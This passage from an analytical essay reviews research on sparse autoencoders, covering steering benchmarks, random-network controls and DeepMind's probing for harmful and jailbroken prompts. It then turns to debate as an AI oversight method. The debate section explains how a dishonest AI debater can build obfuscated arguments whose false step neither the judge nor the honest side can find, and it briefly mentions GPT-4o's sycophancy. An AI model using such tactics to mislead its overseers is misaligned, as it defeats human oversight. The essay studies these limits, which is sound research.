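| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
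| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

The SAEs averaged 0.165, the score a method would get if one response in twelve were perfect and every other response scored zero on at least one criterion. Prompting scored more than five times as high. Difference in means also did better on average, but less consistently, beating the SAE on 58.7% of concepts, with ties counted as half.

### A title about SAEs and a conclusion about steering

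The benchmark paper's title ends with "Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Prompting and difference in means did outperform SAEs, but SAEs outscored linear probes and three other steering methods. The conclusion places steering through activations in general, not just SAEs, far behind prompting and finetuning. Someone who read only the title would think that SAEs had a special problem, when almost every method of their kind did badly.

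The experiments were also narrower in scope than the title. They covered one family of models and one task, adding a named concept to a response using a single feature. For the smaller model, Wu and colleagues had to use SAEs trained on a version without instruction tuning, because no others were available. They did not test removing a concept, but they cited a more encouraging result on that task. Karvonen and colleagues had used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern, in its code, and found that other methods gave no better trade-off.

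Wu and colleagues warned that Neuronpedia's labels often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts, so the SAEs' poor scores were "at least partially a reflection of the limitations of auto-interpretability". They tried to correct for this by using the labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the 0.942 for difference in means. But the newly chosen features were no better at steering the model to write about the concepts.

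### Choosing features by their effect

The first reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), appeared about four months later and argued that many of the features AxBench steered with were the wrong ones. It distinguished input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. Few features do both. Input features are common in a model's early layers and output features in its later ones.

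They illustrated the difference with two features. One, in layer 8, was active on the word "primary". Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model kept repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". The other, in layer 22, promoted words for hair. With steering at a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

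To find output features, Arad and colleagues first passed each feature's direction through the model's final step, which turns activations into words, and listed the 20 tokens that scored highest. They then gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplified the feature, and measured the change in the probability and rank of the best-placed of those tokens. This change is the feature's output score. Measuring it takes one run of the model per feature. It requires no labelled examples, so the method is as unsupervised as the SAE itself.

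Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench test on the 9B model and dropped features with low output scores:

| SAE steering on the 9B model | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

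They described this as a two- to threefold improvement and wrote that careful selection closes most of the gap. That is true of the gap with LoRA, where the best scores close 86% of the original difference at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. The same scores close only 40% and 35% of the gap with prompting, which still scores about twice as high.

The filter also explains less of the gain than the headline suggests. Even without it, the rerun scored well above the figures in AxBench, and that difference accounts for 29% of the total gain at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. Adding the filter multiplied the rerun's scores by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggested that the unfiltered scores might differ from AxBench because their instructions differed from the original sample, which Wu and colleagues had not released, or because ratings by a language model are unstable.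 Either explanation would be a reason for caution about both papers. If repeating the same test can nearly triple a score, small differences between methods in the original table mean little. Arad and colleagues took the other methods' scores from AxBench, so we don't know whether those would have risen as well.

Another problem is that the filter appears to drop a concept along with its feature, instead of finding a better feature for the same concept. If so, the filtered average covers only concepts that have a strong output feature, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. The filtered average is a fair way to test whether some SAE features steer well, but it's less helpful to someone who needs to steer towards a concept that the filter has removed.

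### Features chosen with labelled data

The second reply came in May 2026, 16 months after AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the labels were at fault and replaced them. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users tag each post with its topics. For each feature, they looked for a tag whose posts matched those on which the feature was often active. They discarded rare tags and features with a low output score, then kept the 50 best matches. A feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball", for example, would get that tag as its label.

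They then steered the 9B model at layers 17 and 32, testing each feature with 20 instructions and 20 strengths and using its best strength. With labels from several of the forums, the SAEs scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Steering with features came close to prompting on the concept rating alone, so the remaining gap was mostly in the other two ratings. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering as "controlled damage" to a model.

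They called their work a "partial rebuttal" and stated that SAEs were still not fully competitive with prompting. Their title, "Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines", makes a stronger claim. It is defensible if difference in means counts as the simple baseline, since that method scored far below LoRA in AxBench. But prompting is the simplest baseline and matters most in practice, and the original title is still correct about prompting. Someone who knew only the two titles would think the second paper had overturned the first.

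The comparison with LoRA is also less direct than it sounds. Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA's scores from AxBench, where the concepts were different and often more awkward, instead of training it on their own labels. Prompting improved markedly with the new labels, possibly because they were easier for the model to interpret, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also incorrectly wrote that AxBench used a single strength for all features, when Wu and colleagues had chosen the strength for each concept. Both studies therefore tuned the strength individually, though 20 instructions allow a more reliable choice than ten.

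Researchers hoped SAEs would supply usable controls without labelled data. Supervised selection loses part of that advantage if it takes thousands of tagged posts to find a good feature, and a researcher who has examples of the concept could instead calculate a difference in means or train ReFT-r1 directly. The reply therefore arguably tested a different claim from the original one. But the tags did not alter the features. The SAE had found those directions without supervision, and the new labels showed that some of them had strong and predictable effects that were not apparent from the old labels. This evidence counts against the view that SAE features have little influence on a model, but it doesn't establish that SAEs are an efficient way to steer towards a chosen concept.

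AxBench had already used labelled examples to choose features, without success. It started from a fixed list of concepts and looked for a feature to match each one. Jørgensen and Hansen instead started from every topic the forums had tags for and kept the pairs that matched best, so they could skip any topic for which the SAE had no good feature. Their own checks suggest that the matching mattered more than the output score, which made only a modest difference. Even with the old Neuronpedia labels, the features they selected steered better than random ones.

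Judging by both replies, prompting is still the better way to make a Gemma 2 model write about a given topic. Steering with SAEs can match some kinds of finetuning when researchers are allowed to choose the features, and often the topics too. Jørgensen and Hansen thought steering was less useful in products than in research, where it can directly test a feature's label. If amplifying a "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the label describes a real effect and not an accident of the data. All of these results come from SAEs in a single collection, and Arad and colleagues noted that they had not tested other models or SAE designs.

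The negative verdict on SAE steering was therefore right about prompting but too harsh on the features. It is harder to tell how far the verdict spread through deference. Jørgensen and Hansen wrote in 2026 that optimism about SAEs had faded, but AxBench was only one of several discouraging results, and Google DeepMind's post followed in March 2025. Citation counts wouldn't settle the question, because AxBench came out four months before one reply and 16 months before the other. Researchers who use the benchmark also cite it whether or not they accept its conclusion, as both replies do.

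### Similar scores for a random network

The other January 2025 paper concerned the automatic labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs would seem just as interpretable if the underlying model had learned nothing. They took several sizes of Pythia, an openly available family of language models, and replaced the trained parameters with random numbers in more than one way. They then trained SAEs on the activations of both the trained and the random models.

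Heap and colleagues scored the SAEs with a common automated test. One language model writes a description of a feature, and a language model then judges whether the words highlighted in various passages fit that description, which is easy if the description is good. For models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters, they plotted the results for 100 features per SAE, and the curves for trained and random models looked much alike. In many settings, SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well. Changing the number of features, or how many could be active at once, made little difference in the 160-million-parameter model.

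Heap and colleagues proposed that the interpretable structure found in random networks comes from the text. Any one passage involves only a few of the many things that people write about, and a random network may preserve this sparsity or even add to it. They explored the idea with artificial data made from 512 known features compressed into 256 numbers, with about five features active at a time. With suitable settings, SAEs recovered the known features almost perfectly. SAEs needed far fewer active features to describe this data than to describe random noise, but the difference nearly disappeared after both had passed through a small random network, and even the noise then looked fairly sparse. An SAE can therefore describe a network's activations well with a few features even if the network has learned nothing.

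Heap and colleagues wrote that interpretable features do "not necessarily imply" that an SAE has discovered how the model computes, but they did not conclude that SAEs find nothing real. They also suggested that current tests might miss how abstract a feature is, and recommended random models as a routine control.

### The "dead salmon" comparison

A post on X soon likened such results to a famous neuroscience experiment that showed the danger of careless statistics. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict social emotions.

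The comparison is apt in one respect, because both methods of analysis found meaning where there could be none. But the salmon study discredited a way of analysing scans and did not show that scanners can't detect brain activity. Likewise, Heap and colleagues had shown that a score was unreliable, and a feature may be real even if the score can't show that it is. The retelling went beyond the score and presented the new papers as strong reasons to doubt that SAEs learn anything meaningful.

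A reader on LessWrong then asked for a simple explanation of how much to update on the "SAE = dead salmon news". The result had by then become a slogan. The reader guessed that the news was overblown, because about half of the work on the inner mechanisms of models involved SAEs and so many talented people were unlikely to be wrong. This is cascade reasoning in favour of a method, since it relies on the number of people working on SAEs rather than on the tests they have run.

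The replies varied in how much evidence they gave. One person hadn't yet looked at the papers in detail but guessed that they would not change much for anyone with views similar to his. Another found that Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023, on a random one-layer model. Many of the features were active on just one token, such as "file" or "nature", and the Anthropic researchers could make little sense of the rest. The three sample features from random models in the appendix by Heap and colleagues were also single-token features. A language model can easily describe such a feature and predict when it will be active, so an SAE full of them gets a high score. This second commenter still considered the paper a valid contribution, because it covered larger models and many layers.

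This explanation fits the authors' remark about abstractness and connects the two January papers. Automatic labels work best for features tied to single words. Heap and colleagues found that such labels can score well on a model that has learned nothing, and AxBench used labels from a similar process to choose a feature for steering towards each concept. Both papers share this weakness in the labels, so they are not fully independent evidence against SAEs.

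In one of the more careful retellings, agarriga wrote that the SAEs and their automatic labels "seemed to work just as well" on random models, but added that some of the paper's results were not negative. After the LessWrong discussion, academic work used "dead salmon" as a name for a wider problem, in which SAEs and several other interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of random networks.

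Heap and colleagues later narrowed their paper's title. The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which many people could take as a verdict on SAEs. The ICLR 2026 version was titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which attributes the problem to the metrics. The new abstract limits the finding to "many settings" and describes the usual metrics as useful but insufficient.

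Two papers from 2026, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, still cite the work under its older title. That may only reflect old entries in the researchers' reference files, but anyone who skims the reference lists will see the broader claim. The second paper also supplies new evidence for the narrower claim, since SAEs in which some parts stayed random scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

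## Google DeepMind's March 2025 post on sparse autoencoders

Two months after AxBench and the random-network paper, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that research on SAEs was no longer a priority. The announcement carried more weight than another poor result from elsewhere would have, because members of the team had designed several types of SAE and trained Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs behind the steering results in the previous section.

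Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), a post of research notes that they did not think would suit a paper. Because nobody knows the true features of a language model, nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them, so the team looked for a practical task on which SAEs might compete with simpler methods. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting a deceptive model.

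### Detecting harmful requests

The DeepMind team chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, using the model's activations at layer 20. The label depended on what the user wanted, not on how the model responded. A harmful request therefore still counted as harmful if it came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safety training.

A linear probe for this task gives a weight to every number in the activations. The alternative, a sparse probe, uses the strengths of only a few SAE features. Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do well on prompts like those it was trained on, but they thought the sparse probe might do better out of distribution, on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A probe that uses few features is less able to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

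The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another, and the team added four jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other sources, including a set of toxic-looking prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and featured two jailbreaks that were not in the training set. The team created difficult harmless examples by wrapping harmful text in an innocent task, such as counting its words in the training set, and repeating it in capitals or listing synonyms in the out-of-distribution set.

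The team scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a probe scores three harmful prompts at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, only one of the nine possible pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC does not depend on the threshold used to flag prompts as harmful, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen on familiar prompts will also suit unfamiliar ones.

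The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training examples and a further 1,014 examples of the same kind, and about 0.999 out of distribution. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Sparse probes with about 20 features fitted it and did almost perfectly on similar examples, but they did worse than the linear probe out of distribution, where the team had hoped they would do better.

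The original SAEs may have trailed the linear probe because they were trained on ordinary text and not on the model's own conversations. The team finetuned them on chat data, which closed about half of the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data did not clearly improve the results further.

Smith and colleagues describe a larger gap in their summary than in their detailed results. In the summary, they call the sparse probes "distinctly worse" out of distribution. In the detailed results, they write that probes with five or more features largely closed the gap, although a small one usually remained, and that the best single feature from the finetuned SAEs came close in some cases.

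They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to see what the SAE had lost. The probe's AUROC fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but out of distribution it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the finetuned ones. With the larger drops, the probe misranks roughly one more pair of positive and negative examples in every 20 to 25. The SAEs had evidently discarded information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts.

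### What the loss could mean

The linear probe scored 0.999, so the task could show that SAEs were worse but not that they were noticeably better. Smith and colleagues had allowed for this by deciding in advance to count an SAE as a success if it came close to the baseline while working differently.

The team gave several possible reasons for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a sparse probe would perform poorly even with a perfect SAE. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or they may have represented the accidental patterns as clearly as the real ones, so a sparse probe would not favor the real ones. The team guessed that several of these were true. Only faults in the SAEs would be a reason to build better ones, and the experiment could not distinguish those faults from the other explanations.

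The SAEs also helped the team find a flaw in the data, a benefit not reflected in the scores. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, because all the harmful examples were instructions. A probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks, so the team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe presumably would have learned to rely on the same differences, so it benefited from the cleaning too. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this put SAEs at a slight disadvantage in the comparison, though they thought simpler methods could also have found the problem.

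### Why the team changed course

Smith and colleagues described their probing results as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also relied on other groups' findings that SAEs fell short in probing, steering (in AxBench) and unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. Clear successes against good baselines were few and mostly involved narrow tasks, such as Karvonen and colleagues' work on regular expressions. The team argued that no single failure proved much, since nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs, but that if SAEs were a major advance, finding a use for them should not have been so hard.

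The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so, and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them. But they did not consider SAEs useless or think everyone should stop working on them. They still found SAEs promising for exploring unexplained behaviour in a model, and said they might return to them if someone made progress on the main problems. They asked researchers to spend less effort on improving the balance between reconstruction and sparsity, and more on finding out why SAEs fell short in practice. The team itself planned to compare models with one another, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and try to interpret models that reason at length before answering.

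### A larger study of probing

The main parallel study of probing, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, covered many more tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from a different collection.

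Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a researcher who already has five ordinary methods gains anything by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they selected the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. Under normal conditions, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. They then made the task harder by using very few training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabeling up to half of the training examples. They had expected SAEs to help most here, but found no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions.

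On eight datasets with altered test prompts, SAE probes often generalized worse than an ordinary linear probe. For example, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score dropped to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. An automatic label would describe it as a feature for living rooms, even though it detected the English phrase rather than the concept.

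Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Those probes took the highest value of each feature over the whole prompt instead of reading only the last token. When Kantamneni's team did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when they also let an ordinary probe use the whole prompt, which showed that much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

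A more favourable result came from a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE feature often disagreed with the dataset's labels, and inspection showed that the feature was often correct. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. An ordinary probe could also find such errors, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

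Kantamneni and colleagues said that their work was not "a wholesale critique of the SAE paradigm" and called it a single data point. They repeated this in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, and added that the results were "substantially more negative" than those they had published a few months earlier. Both teams found that someone with labelled examples of a concept should usually train an ordinary probe, but Kantamneni's team showed this in a much wider range of cases than the DeepMind experiment could.

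### Was it a test of SAEs?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs in earlier work, objected that the DeepMind experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that a sparse probe might not work much better than a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, even if the SAE perfectly separated a model's activations into concepts that people understand. In his view, the experiment tested the broader idea that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts. He thought the result was valuable but showed a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where there had been little reason to expect it to help.

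Smith and colleagues partly conceded this point in the post, writing that they had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. Neel Nanda, a co-author, replied to Marks that the probing result was only part of why he had changed his mind. But he maintained that SAEs should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but the gap was large enough to suggest to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

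A commenter on the post also argued that a linear probe is trained to match the dataset's definition of harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different concept. An SAE that correctly identified the model's concept would then score lower because it didn't match the labels. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE features predict what the model does next, such as refusing a request.

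If Marks is right, the experiment reflects better on SAEs but worse on interpretability as a whole. He said that researchers should usually conclude that a task has less need for interpretability when SAEs lose to a method that requires no understanding of the model, such as a linear probe used only as a classifier. Arthur Conmy, another member of the DeepMind team, largely agreed and said he had become more doubtful about interpretability in general.

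Marks preferred tests in which people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, he and his colleagues took a classifier that relied partly on gender to guess people's professions, and removed the features related to gender. They did this without data labelled by gender, which an ordinary gender probe would have needed. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had looked. SAEs may still have an advantage where nobody can collect the right labels, but this example is weaker evidence of that than it first seemed.

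### How others retold the decision

LessWrong's moderators curated the post, recommending it to the site's readers, and praised it for reporting negative results and for seeming "pretty well-calibrated about the extent of the update". The site's podcast released an audio version of *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. The post has a score of 117 from readers' votes on *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, LessWrong's list of the team's posts, while the two parts of the previous update have 73 and 80. Both the recommendation and the podcast led people to the original text, with its qualifications.

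Some shorter retellings were less exact. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that attempts to reverse-engineer AI systems part by part had produced almost nothing in over a decade. Two versions of their article open with different accounts of the DeepMind decision:

| Version | Who made the announcement | What they were "deprioritizing" |
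|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | Google DeepMind | "its work on mechanistic interpretability" |
| Website | Google DeepMind researchers | "work on sparse autoencoders, their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability" |

The website version, on AI Frontiers, matches what the team had written. The newsletter version presents a decision about one method as a decision about a whole field, and attributes it to the company. Smith and colleagues had called interpreting the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem, and they planned to take up other interpretability projects. Further down, both versions include the same paragraph correctly identifying SAEs as the area DeepMind had deprioritised, but a subscriber who read only the newsletter's opening would have missed it.

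The wording matters because Hendrycks and Hiscott use the decision as evidence for their larger case. They recommended studying patterns across many neurons instead, an approach Hendrycks had helped to develop. A laboratory's loss of interest in SAEs supports that proposal much less than a loss of interest in mechanistic interpretability would.

The blogger agarriga wrote that people were telling him SAEs don't work, implying that he should work on something else. He considered this an overcorrection and thought the DeepMind post had been the turning point. But his own summary left out qualifications and made the team's decision sound firmer than it was. He wrote that the team was "stopping work" on SAEs and moving to probes. The team had said that SAEs would remain among its tools and that it might return to researching them. It recommended linear probes for monitoring that takes little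 compute, but they were not among the projects it planned to take up.

By August 2025, scepticism about interpretability as a whole was common enough for Christopher Potts to answer it point by point in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He recalled that researchers had once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and said it was wiser to proceed "claim by claim" than to dismiss entire areas. Against the charge that interpretability had never improved a model, he cited several improvements, including better designs for image classifiers and language models. Some of these came from informal analysis that sceptics might not count as interpretability. He did not mention SAEs or the DeepMind post.

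Potts conceded more on safety, where he had no success story to offer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and corrected it with further training and new instructions, apparently without help from interpretability. He also thanked his colleagues Zhengxuan Wu and Aryaman Arora, who had led the AxBench study, for their comments on his draft. He took their negative results about one method seriously without extending the verdict to the whole field.

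### Evidence since the post

Researchers were using SAEs and related methods for other purposes at about the time of the DeepMind post. According to agarriga, Anthropic's many examples in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of how a model arrives at its answers, relied on keeping whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct as a separate "error" term. If that term matters for an answer, researchers know that the features don't fully explain it. An SAE that loses a good deal of information can therefore still be useful, as long as people can see when the loss matters. Conmy called Anthropic's progress exciting, but thought SAEs were still far from improving safety in ways that other methods could not.

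Two studies from 2026 examined how researchers judge SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers built from about 20 of 3,200 known features. Some features were common and others rare, as in real text. Four types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. One type, TopK, recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

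These results confirm the DeepMind team's worry that good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the right features. They also show that results can depend greatly on the SAE's design, at least on artificial data, so they don't support a single verdict on all SAEs. A short summary of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, says that SAEs recover about 9% of the features and are "barely better than random baselines", but it omits the TopK exception.

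The random baselines were the SAEs with random parts from the previous section, which were nearly as interpretable as fully trained SAEs. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, they scored 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of editing one fact about a subject without changing others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs.

However, the strongest baseline was only partly random. It let each feature's direction move away from its random starting point as long as their cosine similarity stayed at 0.8 or higher (1 means identical). A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to one perpendicular to the starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions could not move at all, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, but for probing with one feature, completely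 random directions matched trained ones in at least one setting. Korznikov and colleagues described their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, and tracked the scores of other SAEs as they trained. He advised against using two of the measures because, at some settings, they gave SAEs lower scores with more training, and one varied between runs by 23% of its average. The most reliable measure was based on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled, but it still did not distinguish well between slightly different versions of the same design.

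Because the tests are unreliable, some of the progress reported before 2025 may have been noise, and real improvements since then may have gone unnoticed. Work on SAEs has also continued. In 2026, Chanin still described them as a core tool of interpretability and wanted better tests so that people could improve them.

### Cascade or convergence?

The DeepMind team ran its own experiment and read other groups' evidence rather than just noting their conclusions, so it did not join a cascade. Doubts were also spreading before the post appeared. Besides the January papers, agarriga mentions a group led by Lee Sharkey that had already given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons. Specialists' opinions seem to have converged mainly because of several results.

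However, those results were not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind post and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Conmy was an author of the unlearning study that the post cites. AxBench came from a separate group, but it tested Gemma Scope SAEs, as did the DeepMind team and, in their main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues. A weakness specific to Gemma Scope could have affected all three, although the repetition on Llama makes this less likely.

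We can use the model from the first section to estimate roughly how much this overlap weakens the evidence. If four independent tests are each right 70% of the time and all come out negative, the odds against the method are almost 30 to one. If the overlap makes them worth only two independent tests, the odds are 5.4 to one. The real tests concerned different tasks, so neither figure applies directly. In one respect the overlap makes the evidence more credible, because several of these researchers had spent years developing SAEs and had good reason to hope for a better result.

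The negative verdict was right for someone who has labelled examples and wants to detect a known concept, because an ordinary linear probe takes less compute and is usually at least as good. The studies from 2026 have not refuted the team's broader forecast that SAEs would not transform interpretability, but that forecast is harder to test. The claim that "SAEs don't work" is broader than both conclusions. It also covers uses such as finding faults in a dataset, where the DeepMind team had found SAEs helpful, and suggesting explanations for a model's behaviour, where the team expected them to be useful.

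Deference probably played a larger part among people who knew the post only from retellings. They learned that a leading team had moved on from SAEs, the kind of visible choice that starts a cascade, and could easily miss that the team had given a limited set of reasons. There is little direct evidence for this beyond agarriga's account of his conversations. He also attributed much of the earlier enthusiasm for SAEs to Nanda's charisma and to the many young researchers Nanda was mentoring. If he is right, deference also led some people to take up SAEs.

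## Debate as an oversight method after the obfuscated-arguments post

Two findings have counted against debate, the oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a less informed judge. In 2020, researchers trying to improve debate described a kind of dishonest argument that debate could not expose. In 2022, two studies found that reading arguments for both sides did not help people answer hard questions about a story. The 2020 finding concerns very long arguments, while the 2022 studies used short ones, so a reply to one may not address the other.

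### The original proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a game in which two AI systems each answer the same question. The systems then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks one winner, the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

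"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters have narrowed the dispute to a single fact, so the judge doesn't have to compare every destination on every point.

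The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, telling the truth is the best way to win. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question for each setting and worried that human judges might side with whatever they already believed. Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. When two competing agents chose which six pixels a classifier saw, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

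They also had a mathematical reason for hope. Suppose a debater states how many primes are below 2²⁰, about a million, and how many lie in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent points to that half. After 20 rounds of halving, only one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. In complexity theory terms, debates like this let a judge with limited computing time solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A judge who checks a single system's answers can solve only problems in NP, which most researchers believe is a much smaller class.

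However, this reasoning assumes perfect play. The opponent must always know which half contains the error.

### An error that neither side can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to block most of these tactics. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning suited her. Under the new rules for AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater, which would not know how the debate had gone since.

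The post reported no remedy for what it called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument has so many steps that neither can tell which one is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano described how to build an obfuscated argument. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then defends each of them in the same way, using new statements of uncertain truth, which gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, of which still only one is false.

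To see what this does to a judge, take an argument with 100 plausible steps, one of which is false. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. Suppose the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that all 100 steps are correct or that exactly one is false, and checks some of them at random:

| Steps checked | Chance of finding the false step, if there is one | Judge's confidence in the argument if every checked step is correct |
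|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 53% |
| 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 90 | 90% | 91% |

The judge learns little until she has checked most of the argument, which debate was supposed to spare her. She can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can also be long. A dishonest opponent can respond to a correct 100-step argument by claiming that it contains a mistake he can't find, which is exactly what an honest debater would say about an obfuscated argument.

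Random checks work better when an argument can survive more errors. If the conclusion of a 100-step argument fails only when at least 20 steps are false, ten random checks will expose a bad argument about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. Debate might still verify arguments that are too large for a person to follow unaided, but only if they are small compared with the computation used in training. In complexity terms, the problems debate could handle shrank from PSPACE to MA, which roughly covers problems with a proof short enough to write out in full.

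The obfuscated-arguments post described the problem as possibly "an important quantitative limitation" and did not claim that debate had failed. It said that Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. The new finding was that people could often create the problem in ordinary language, in ways that were hard to tell from honest play. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. When a reader asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if those experts could find the errors, the answer was "Not systematically".

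After Barnes and Christiano's post, researchers could still look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find errors, or for other grounds to trust what a model has learned from data.

### Changing who has to find the error

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. Under their protocols, an honest debater can always win with a feasible amount of computation, even if the opponent uses vastly more. But according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, the written argument can be too long for an AI system to produce even when the system's own computation is short.

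Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to exploring one branch of an argument at a time, but gave the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks the answer down into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
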